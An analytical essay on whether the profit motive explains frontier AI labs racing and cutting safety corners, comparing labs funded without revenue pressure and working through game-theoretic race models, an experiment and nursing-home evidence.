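# Frontier AI labs without revenue pressure, and whether profit explains racing

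## The profit-motive explanation and how these labs could test it

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Critics accuse such labs of racing, which means developing or releasing models faster than a lab would choose to without rivals, in order to be first or not to fall behind. They also accuse them of corner-cutting, which means skipping or shortening safety work that the lab or its peers consider necessary.

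The usual explanation for both is money. Ethics Unwrapped, a business-ethics website at the University of Texas, treats the labs' neglect of safety as an example of the collateral damage companies cause when they strive only for profit. Writers often assume, without noticing, that if the labs compete, they compete for money. TechSpot, a technology news site, quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio on "a very competitive race between the leading labs" that draws them towards capability, but in its own summary the site blames commercial pressure. Those claims differ, because people also compete for fame, for their country, or because they distrust whoever would otherwise win.

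Some labs have been funded for years by a parent company, donors, the founder's hedge fund, patient investors or a public funder rather than by sales. If the need to sell makes labs race, these labs should have raced less.

### From sales to skipped safety work

According to the profit-motive explanation, a lab's money depends on sales, and sales depend on having the best model. No lead lasts long, so a lab has to move fast to have the best model. Safety work takes time, so a lab in a hurry does less of it.

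Even when a startup still lives on investment rather than income, its funding depends on sales. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on compulsory insurance for frontier AI, points out that a startup can lose its backers if its revenue doesn't grow as promised. It also suggests that managers probably put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety.

It is less clear whether sales go to the best model, since customers also consider price. In May 2024 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a model, V2, that cost about one-seventieth as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba then cut their prices, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of a 2024 interview with the lab's founder, Liang Wenfeng. A company under pressure to sell can therefore respond by making its models cheaper, which is not obviously dangerous.

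How briefly a lead lasts is easier to document. In November 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had new models out at about the same time. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter (*AI #195*) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

Safety work takes time, staff and computing power that a lab could spend on a stronger model, and the lab gets only part of the benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure because many harms from AI fall on third parties, and a company has less reason to pay for preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. In one much-cited case, OpenAI turned from a research lab into a company focused on products and revenue after the success of ChatGPT in late 2022, and this reportedly left its chief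 scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and his team with fewer resources for studying the risks of advanced AI. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* gives this account, drawing on the Wall Street Journal.

Some people think the profit motive encourages safety. *Why AI safety should be for profit*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies act on safety when lawsuits, fines and nervous investors make neglect expensive, and points to cybersecurity, where costly breaches created a large industry of defenders. This argument has some merit, but it depends on who pays for the harm. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others compete to build products on it. Competition generally led the product companies to spend more on safety than would have maximised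 the industry's profit. The language model's provider, whose position matches a frontier lab's, could spend too little because it did not collect the full value of its safety work. Tsoy considered harms such as toxic output, misuse and misinformation. The incentive is presumably even weaker for a catastrophe that no court could remedy.

Markets also don't reliably punish companies for cutting corners. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, notes that both companies are still giants of their industries.

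### Three pressures that the word "profit" covers

Revenue pressure is a lab's need to sell products now to keep operating. Investor pressure is its backers' expectation of a return, whether now or later. The profit motive proper is the desire for money among those who own or control the lab. The four-step explanation starts from revenue pressure, but a lab without revenue pressure can still be subject to the other two.

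Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, shows how a lab without revenue pressure can still face pressure from investors. It said that it would release nothing until it had built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly all fields. Its founding statement called its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", which does not rule out longer-term ones. Hetzner (2024), reporting the launch for Fortune, found it unclear how SSI would earn its investors a return. Two years on, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* put the money raised at $7 billion and reported that some of the investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product.

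In its first years, DeepSeek had neither sort of pressure. Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for everything, and the lab had no outside shareholders. It sold access to its models at what Liang called a small margin above cost, but it did not depend on the income. Liang said the aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or beats people at most intellectual work, and not a quick profit. Yet he held nearly 90% of a company that investors valued at more than $50 billion in 2026, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, and outsiders cannot tell how much the prospect of getting rich motivated him.

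So a lab that does not need to sell anything is a fair test of revenue pressure but only a partial test of the profit motive. A better test of the profit motive would be a lab whose owners and backers could not profit even if it succeeded.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say profit explains the race may mean any of three things, and the behavior of a lab without revenue pressure bears on each differently.

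The necessary-cause version is that labs would not race without the profit motive. It is the strongest version and the easiest to refute, because a single lab that raced with no one behind it seeking money would refute it. It predicts that a lab with no need to sell anything will keep a calm pace only if its owners and backers have also given up on a return. If SSI raced, that would therefore not refute it. If early OpenAI, a nonprofit that lived on donations, raced, that would come much closer to refuting it.

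The contributing-cause version is that the profit motive makes labs race more than they otherwise would. If so, a lab that doesn't need to sell should leave longer gaps between releases, and delay them more readily, than it would if it needed customers. Nobody can observe how the same lab would have behaved under that pressure, but researchers can compare it with commercial labs of the same period, or with itself after it starts selling, when its pace should rise. Most thoughtful people probably hold this version. Almost no single case can refute it, because a donor-funded lab that raced might have raced harder with a product to sell.

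In the structural version of the explanation, a competitive market sets the pace for every lab in it, however each is funded. It predicts that a lab with no need to sell will race about as hard as its commercial rivals for as long as it competes with them. On this account, profit still drives the race, but through the market as a whole, so changing one lab's funding will not slow that lab down.

A model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn gives the structural version a mechanism. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, reports that firms in the model may keep racing even when the expected value of reaching AGI has turned negative. A catastrophe would hit them whether they took part or not, so they may as well try to win. This reasoning requires only that each firm value being first. It doesn't depend on next quarter's revenue,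 and a firm could want to be first for reasons other than money.

This creates an awkward problem. If a lab without revenue pressure races alongside commercial labs, the structural version is right about it, but so is someone who thinks that profit has nothing to do with the matter and that labs race for glory or out of fear. The two views part company over the years before there was a market to speak of. On the structural version, labs should have been noticeably slower before ChatGPT showed that millions of people wanted such a product. If they were already racing then, that market cannot have been the cause. (The hope of a later market might have been, which brings back investor pressure and the profit motive.)

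### The labs

The years below are approximate because a lab rarely loses its protection on a particular day. "Frontier" refers to the lab's position during the protected years.

| Lab | Who paid | Years in which sales did not matter | At the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Google, its parent company | 2014 to about 2023 | Yes |
| Meta's AI groups | Meta's advertising business | 2013 to at least 2025 | Close to it in 2024, behind in 2025 |
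| OpenAI | Donors; from 2019 also investors with capped returns | Late 2015 to 2020 | Yes, by 2019 |
| Anthropic | Early investors, several of them worried about AI risk | 2021 to early 2023 | Close to it |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund | 2023 to mid-2026 | A little behind it |
| Safe Superintelligence | Investors who accept a long wait | From 2024 | Unknown |
| Academic and nonprofit groups | Grants, donations and public computing centres | Throughout | No |

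The timing of a lab's years without revenue pressure matters as much as its funding. OpenAI's, and most of DeepMind's, came before the mass market for chatbots, and Anthropic's ended just as that market opened. DeepSeek and SSI have operated only since it opened, while Meta has operated both before and after. The early labs therefore help test whether labs race without a market, while the later ones help test a different version of the claim, which is whether private money can shield a lab from a market that already exists.

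DeepSeek is no longer protected from revenue pressure. In June 2026 it completed its first outside funding round, on terms meant to limit investors' influence. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that most investors got no votes and must keep their stakes for five years. Mint reports that some still pushed for more ways to charge users. By November, after a second round, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) described the market as waiting for commercial results.

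### Signs of racing and of corner-cutting

Nobody can look up how fast a lab would have gone without rivals, so racing has to show itself through signs. Five are reasonably easy to observe from outside:

- The interval between major releases, and whether it shrinks as rivals speed up. Better methods also shorten everyone's intervals, so the comparison has to be with other labs of the same year.
- Growth in computing power. SSI had no product to sell in July 2026 when it announced a deal with the chipmaker Nvidia that the companies said would multiply its computing capacity by ten, as The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* reports. That hardly looks like a lab taking its time, though a lab can also use chips for safety research.
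- Replies to rivals' releases, such as a launch that a lab brings forward by a week because a competitor has announced one.
- A stated aim to be first or fast. Safe Superintelligence wrote that it planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Statements like this are cheap, and founders make them partly to recruit staff.
- Willingness to delay. I.e., does the lab ever hold back a model that it could have released?

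Delay looks like the best of these, because the lab gives something up. But commercial labs delay too. Zvi recounts in *AI #188* that OpenAI, with enormous revenue at stake, pulled the planned GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 because of alignment failures (roughly, the model did not reliably do what its developers intended). And a delay need not come from caution. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments for free. It would help to know what the lab did with the extra time.

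Corner-cutting leaves a paper trail, at least at labs that publish anything:

- A safety framework, meaning published rules on which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and what it does if it finds them.
- Tests before release, and how long the testers had.
- Outside testers. OpenAI, for instance, announced in 2026 that it would allow some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the lab, and Zvi, in *AI #197*, covers the announcement.
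- A system card (also called a model card), which is the report that a lab publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. It may come on the day of release, weeks later or never.
- Promises kept. A lab that promised little and delivered it scores well here, so this sign needs reading together with the others.

Testing before release matters more when a lab publishes open weights (the trained model's parameters), which let anyone run and change the model. The lab cannot recall the model if someone later finds a dangerous ability in it. DeepSeek has always published open weights, and Meta did so for years.

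These signs share two defects. First, labs began publishing safety frameworks only in 2023, so DeepMind in 2016 or OpenAI in 2019 would score zero on a practice that did not yet exist. It is fairer to judge labs in those years by the few measures their peers then thought necessary. Second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence on the long-term effectiveness of the safety measures that leading developers have adopted. A full set of documents therefore shows that a lab did the customary work, but not necessarily that its models are safe.

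### Why the comparison is weak

Seven rows are a tiny sample, and even fewer are usable because the academic groups were never at the frontier and nobody outside SSI knows how close SSI is to it.

The labs didn't get their funding at random, either, so their conduct may be due to a confounder, which here means a factor other than funding that differs between the labs along with their funding and could explain what they did. DeepSeek has several. It works in China, under American limits on chip exports. Liang told his interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the problem, but that the bans on advanced chips were. He also estimated that Chinese labs needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs to get the same result. If DeepSeek released models more slowly than OpenAI did, limited access to chips might explain it even if High-Flyer's funding had no effect.

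DeepSeek was also behind the leading labs, which affects both sets of signs. A lab that is catching up can move quickly by copying others, without taking new risks. Its staff can tell themselves that testing for dangerous capabilities is the leading lab's job. It also has more reason to release its models' weights, since this attracts attention and recruits.

The founders' beliefs also differ. ChinaTalk notes that DeepSeek's mission statement mentioned curiosity about AGI but not safety, while Sutskever put the word "safe" in his company's name. Differences in the two labs' safety practices might therefore reflect what Liang and Sutskever believe more than whether the money came from a hedge fund or venture capital.

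Selection makes the problem worse by making it more likely that the labs in the table are ones that raced, whatever the influence of sales. Investors who are willing to wait for returns fund people who promise something enormous. Investors put about $2 billion into SSI when it had roughly 20 employees and nothing to sell, mainly because of Sutskever himself, as JNS reports. A founder who proposed to go slowly would probably have raised less. A lab that raised the money and then went slowly would also fall behind the frontier and drop out of the comparison.

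The last problem is that labs without revenue pressure hire from the same small pool of researchers as commercial labs and buy from the same few chipmakers. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* reports that DeepSeek turned to outside investors to pay for computing capacity and better employee benefits. Commercial rivals help set the price of both. If the market speeds everyone up, protected and commercial labs will look alike even though profit drives the whole race. Both the structural version and the view that profit does not matter at all therefore predict no difference between them.

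Research on nursing homes shows what a proper sample looks like. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, BMJ, 2009) reviewed 82 studies with data from 1965 to 2003. In 40 of them, every statistically significant difference favoured the nonprofit homes. In three, every one favoured the for-profit homes, and 37 had mixed results. (In the remaining two, presumably most but not all significant differences pointed the same way.) In the pooled results, nonprofit homes had 11% more or better-qualified staffing (95% confidence interval 7% to 14%) and lower odds of pressure ulcers (odds ratio 0.91). They also used physical restraints less and had fewer failings in government inspections, but those differences could have been due to chance. Results varied a great deal between studies, and none of the reviewers' hypotheses explained why.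 The reviewers found no randomised trials and thought there never would be any. Even with this many studies, they wrote that causes are hard to prove from observation alone.

Later studies have not all agreed. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes*, which covered 10,168 homes, found lower quality in the for-profit ones in 23 of 30 comparisons between homes of similar price, but the differences were small. In Sweden, *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* found no significant difference between nonprofit and for-profit homes. With only seven labs to compare, the results will be much more open to dispute than those from thousands of nursing homes.

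The nursing home analogy also has a limit. Nonprofit and for-profit homes both face pressure to cover their costs, but only for-profit homes have owners who can take the surplus, so comparing them isolates something close to the profit motive. The labs are mostly the reverse case, because they have no revenue pressure but often still hope to profit.

Two ideas from this field do apply to AI labs. Ronald, McGregor and colleagues (2016) note in *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* that some nonprofit homes in mostly for-profit areas behave like their commercial competitors and pursue revenue at the expense of quality. For-profit homes tend to be better where public and nonprofit homes dominate. This is the structural version of the profit-motive explanation in another industry, and it suggests that a lab's competitive environment could matter as much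 as its own finances.

The other idea is to follow one institution through a change of ownership. American and Swedish studies found that some measures of quality fell after homes converted to for-profit ownership, though homes that choose to convert may already differ from the rest. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek all went through something similar when they began to depend on customers or outside investors. In each case the country and most of the founders stayed the same, which removes several confounders and probably makes this the best comparison available. But it doesn't settle whether outside money causes a lab to speed up. DeepSeek sought investors in order to buy more computing power, so if it now speeds up, it may have sought them because it had already decided to go faster.

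## What race models predict when sales are taken out

A mathematical model allows a cleaner comparison than the labs' own history, because a modeller can remove the money from a race and see whether the teams still cut corners. The result depends on the modeller's assumptions, so no model can show why actual labs race. But a model can show whether a race needs a profit motive to start, and how much less intense it might be without one.

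### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

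µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, teams differ so much in skill that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins, but when µ is close to 0, the winner depends almost entirely on who skimps.

Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much worse the team finds a rival's success than its own. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

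In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team gains by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. They derived it as follows:

1. If all teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n.
2. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
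3. Winning is worth s to the team, and letting an equally careful rival win is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the team gains εse/µ.
4. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. This costs it ε/n.
5. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

The teams choose a safety level of s = µ/(en) when µ is less than en, and complete safety, s = 1, otherwise. The probability of disaster is 1 − s, which is 1 − µ/(en) in the first case and 0 in the second.

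The number of teams affects only what a team gives up in step 4. A team in a race with many others will probably lose, so it gives up little by making its own victory more dangerous.

The model includes no customers, prices or revenue. Armstrong and colleagues call a safe win "successful and profitable", but its value of 1 could equally represent fame, or relief at having kept the technology from somebody worse. Money matters only as one of the things that can raise e, because a lab that would lose its market to a rival has one more reason to mind the rival's success.

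Suppose that µ = 1 and that removing money lowers enmity, e, from 1 to 0.5. These values are my illustration, not the paper's, and nobody has measured how much of the labs' enmity is about money. The probability of disaster then falls from 50% to 0 with two teams, but only from 80% to 60% with five. Money can therefore matter a good deal, and the race can still continue without it.

Even the fall to 0 depends on setting e at 0.5, the highest enmity at which two teams are completely safe. At e = 0.6 the probability of disaster is 17%. Five teams would have to reduce their enmity to 0.2 before they took every precaution.

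The result also depends on teams not knowing their own or each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought this fairly realistic in 2013, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Labs now run their models on many of the same public tests, so they presumably have a better idea of where they stand. The paper also covers two cases in which teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the best team wins and chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team, so a larger lead lets it be more careful.

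Applying the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to the same illustration gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Once teams know something about their capabilities, removing money no longer makes even the two-team race safe. It still helps in every case.

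Armstrong and colleagues emphasized the finding that information increases the danger, but a later model, from *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, qualifies it. In this model, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. In less decisive races, public knowledge does more good than harm, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. More decisive races in the model are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones under most assumptions.

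A lab that stops caring about sales might stop competing for customers but still race to build AGI first. That race may be more dangerous than the competition for customers, and more decisive, since several companies can sell chatbots at once but only one can be the first to build AGI.

All the teams in the 2013 model have the same enmity, so it doesn't cover one insulated lab among commercial ones, which is the situation of DeepSeek in its first years or of Safe Superintelligence. Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmity as a possible refinement but don't work it out, though the two-team case isn't hard. In the example here, µ is still 1, both labs are still ignorant of their capabilities, and the commercial lab has e = 1 while the insulated one has e = 0.5. As before, each lab lowers its safety until the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the extra risk.

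In the resulting equilibrium (again an illustration, not a result from the paper), the commercial lab chooses a safety level of about 0.68 and the insulated lab about 0.78. The probability of disaster is about 28%, compared with 50% for two commercial labs and 0% for two insulated ones. The insulated lab would take every precaution against a lab like itself, so it cuts corners here only because its rival is commercial. This is a small example of the structural version of the profit-motive explanation. The insulated lab also affects its rival. The commercial lab would choose 0.5 against another commercial lab, but it is more careful here because it wins about 60% of the time and so has more to lose from an unsafe AI.

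### Gan's labs and their "commercial" prize

Armstrong and colleagues left open how large these effects might be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives numbers for a race between three labs, but these describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real industry. The race covers a takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

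Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. It always uses 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys what all of them stand to gain. Otherwise, every lab keeps a fixed stake, and one also wins a prize. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A one-year head start over a rival multiplies the lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

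In Gan's model, three racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If all three must instead spend the same share, set to maximise their joint payoff, that share falls to 0.06%, the period lasts 69 months and the probability of catastrophe falls to 6%.

Three things make a racing lab reluctant to slow down. Gan measures each by how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) before the lab would accept it:

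- Discounting, i.e. preferring a payoff sooner to the same payoff later, contributes 0.0025.
- The shared hazard contributes 0.005. Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because the other two bear the rest.
- The contest for the prize contributes 0.075.

The total is about 0.083, which is 33 times what the labs would require under a common rule. On this measure the contest looks overwhelmingly important. Its share of the difference in catastrophe probability is less clear, because the answer depends on the order in which one removes the forces:

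| Contest's share of the gap between racing and a common rule | If racing carries a 75% risk | If racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed after the shared hazard | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The order of removing the two forces matters because they multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates behaves as though every private benefit of speed, including the better chance of the prize, were three times as large. Removing either force therefore weakens the other. At the lower risk level, the shared hazard accounts for slightly more of the racing on average, and would do so even among labs with no interest in money.

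Customers use nearly half the computing power in this model, but what they pay isn't part of the labs' payoffs. The labs therefore race without revenue pressure. They are still racing for what Gan calls a commercial prize, so they resemble a lab whose investors are willing to wait for an enormous return.

The prize probably doesn't need to be commercial. In the equations, it is an amount that only one lab gets, with better odds for labs that arrive earlier. Credit for a discovery, national leadership, a decisive say in how people use the technology or any other prize that the labs can't share would have the same effect. If the prize doesn't depend on arrival dates, the contest disappears, and the labs in Gan's model put only 0.33% of their computing power into capability research, take 55 months and face a 12% probability of catastrophe.

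Money is among the easier prizes to share. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines agreements in which firms promise to share the winner's gains. In theory, an agreement made before there is a clear leader can guarantee full safety and leave the firms better off, provided that they all want to join and trust each other to pay. Governments can also use financial penalties to punish recklessness. *The Suicide Region* (2025), another model of a race to AGI, calculates how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again. Neither remedy would do much about a founder who mainly wanted to be first, so a race for glory could be harder to stop than a race for money.

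Gan also calculates what happens when the prize is a third of its original size and the labs' other stakes stay the same. The labs then put 8.4% of their computing power into capability research and face a 49% probability of catastrophe. This suggests that if money made up two-thirds of what labs were racing for, removing it would reduce the danger considerably but leave it far above the 6% under a common rule. The contributing-cause version would predict this result.

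The contest's exact share is uncertain because Gan didn't observe how strongly the prize depends on speed. He assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. Discounting and shared hazard couldn't fully explain such a fast race at a 75% risk, so the contest had to account for the rest. If labs hurry for some other reason, such as underestimating the danger, the contest's share would include that effect too.

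The assumed danger matters even more. As the risk of racing falls from 25% to 15%, the contest's share of the gap, with the contest removed first, falls from 69% to 35%, and it reaches zero at a risk of about 12%. Below that, impatience and the shared hazard are enough to push labs beyond the assumed speed without any prize. Gan mentions surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10%, although those estimates aren't specific to a full-speed takeoff and so should be lower than the figure the model needs. A lab whose leaders put the risk in that range, even a charity, might race because it wanted the benefits of AI soon and didn't count the danger to everyone else.

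The number of labs also has a large effect, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In Gan's model, labs spend 11% on capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four. A change of funders wouldn't alter the number of labs.

Gan also examined a case close to that of a single insulated lab. One lab slows to the 0.06% that the common rule would set, and the other two act in their own interest. Those two slow from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. A cautious lab can't count on its rivals to slow down, because they respond to small acts of restraint by slowing if the prize is large compared with their other stakes and speeding up if it is small. On these numbers, an insulated lab that chose to go slowly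 would reduce the risk, but mostly through its own restraint.

### Publishing everything

Gan finds that if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, labs acting separately slow to the pace that the common rule would have set. Publication removes the contest because all the labs work from a single shared frontier, so nobody can get ahead and speed doesn't improve anyone's chance of the prize. It also removes the shared-hazard problem, because each lab's research moves every lab forward and so raises the danger for itself as much as for the others. The result is unusual because it holds whatever the prize is.

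Stopping labs from getting ahead of each other does more than removing the prize, which leaves the shared-hazard problem in place. It would also work on labs with very different motives, since neither a lab that wanted glory nor one that wanted profit could get ahead.

Real openness falls far short of this ideal, as Gan acknowledges. Labs publish late, which gives them a head start, and keep some research private. When DeepSeek publishes open weights, for instance, it shares a finished model rather than each discovery as it happens. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the race model leaves out. Gan is concerned with AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, but immediate publication could increase the risk that criminals or terrorists will misuse a capable model.

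### Firms that slow down to protect their profits

Two other models from 2026 do include profit-seeking firms. In one, the desire for profit can be a reason to slow down.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn profits continuously and can change speed at any time. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Safety advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race, with both going at full speed whatever happens, or pace, which roughly means that the leader waits for safety and for its rival to catch up.

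Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the hazard. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development. There are three cases:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain permanent pacing.
- If the hazard is between that and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
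- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, which is between them. Both firms would be better off if both paced. But a leading firm that paces while its rival races earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too, so each keeps racing if it expects the other to.

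In the middle range, two firms with identical finances might race or pace, depending only on what each expects of the other, which makes labs hard to compare. A protected lab that raced might have paced with the same funding and a more trustworthy rival. The reasoning doesn't depend on profit. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to AI competition between the United States and China, where the players would be governments.

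They then added a delay between when a firm develops a capability and when its rival sees it. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before anyone responds. If the hazard is high enough, pacing survives any delay. In the model, a firm's capability becomes visible when the firm deploys it. A lab with nothing to sell has less reason to deploy anything, so its rivals may find it harder to tell whether it is racing, which could make it harder for them to slow down.

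This result can be reconciled with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous. Their teams choose a safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to hurry, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can respond to cheating.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Once the number of firms passes a threshold, they may go on racing even after AGI has become a bad bet. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the same threshold. Below it, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms have room to spend on both speed and safety, as UChicago News explains, while above it they can make AGI less safe.

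Patient money from a rich parent company or a founder's hedge fund frees a lab from having to sell, but it also gives the lab more to spend. People who explain racing by the profit motive tend to overlook this second effect. In a crowded field, the extra spending could make the race more dangerous even if the lab felt no commercial pressure.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about what one careful lab can do. If a firm convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down in response, and everyone may end up better off. A publicly supported project that put safety first could have the same effect. But the commitment has to be about speed, because a lab that promises only to sell nothing, as Safe Superintelligence did, gives its rivals no reason to think it will be slow.

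### An experiment with real people

All these models assume that labs calculate their best response and follow it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play such a race for money. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company developing a technology against one competitor.

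In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. The unsafe choice also paid slightly more immediately. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending at the end of each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback was proportional to the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

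The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. People chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, didn't predict their choices either.

The clearest other pattern was that people copied their opponents. The odds of an unsafe choice were between 1.8 and 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical specification, when the opponent had just made one. This resembles the insulated lab in the two-team illustration, which cut corners only because its rival did.

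The effect in the paper's title is much weaker. In the fullest specification, when both players had chosen safely in the previous round, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third (coefficient −0.296 per step of lead, p = 0.048). Without a control for the player's first choice, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). In simpler specifications the sign was reversed, but those estimates weren't significant at the 5% level either.

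The rules offer a simpler explanation for why losing players took risks than fear of falling behind. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a losing player had almost nothing to lose by taking risks. A real lab that is behind might reason similarly about its reputation, but it can't expect to escape a catastrophe by coming second.

Every participant had a rival and played for cash, so the experiment can't separate the wish to win from the wish for money. A better test of the profit-motive explanation would have some pairs play for £2 and others only for the title of winner. If the second group chose the unsafe option as often as the first, it would be hard to argue that people need a financial reward to race.

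## Paid for by a parent company: DeepMind inside Google, and Meta

Google earns most of its income from advertising, and for almost a decade it spent part of that income on DeepMind, a London lab that sold very little to anyone else. Meta also funds its AI research from advertising. Neither lab was under pressure to earn revenue, because its parent company paid for salaries and chips.

A lab funded by a parent company is still subject to the parent's profit motive. The parent expects something in return, such as better products, prestige that attracts researchers, or ownership of whatever the lab eventually invents. It can wait years for this because its other business keeps it solvent. If that business comes under threat, the parent may demand results sooner, and a lab with no income of its own is in a poor position to refuse.

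### What DeepMind cost Google

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for £400 million, or about $650 million at the time. Demis Hassabis, the lab's co-founder and chief executive, has said he sold partly so he could spend his time on research instead of raising money. The figures below for 2017 and 2018 come from Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*, and the 2019 figures from BusinessLive's *Google’s DeepMind swallows £1.1bn in funding as losses mount* (2020).

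| Year | Revenue | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54.4m | £302.2m |
| 2018 | £102.8m | £470.2m |
| 2019 | £265.5m | £476.6m |

DeepMind's losses came to about £1.25 billion over three years. Google covered them with loans, and by the end of 2018 DeepMind owed £1.04 billion, due the following year, a debt most startups would not survive. DeepMind reported in its 2019 accounts that a related company, Google Ireland Holdings, had waived repayment of £1.1 billion in loans and interest.

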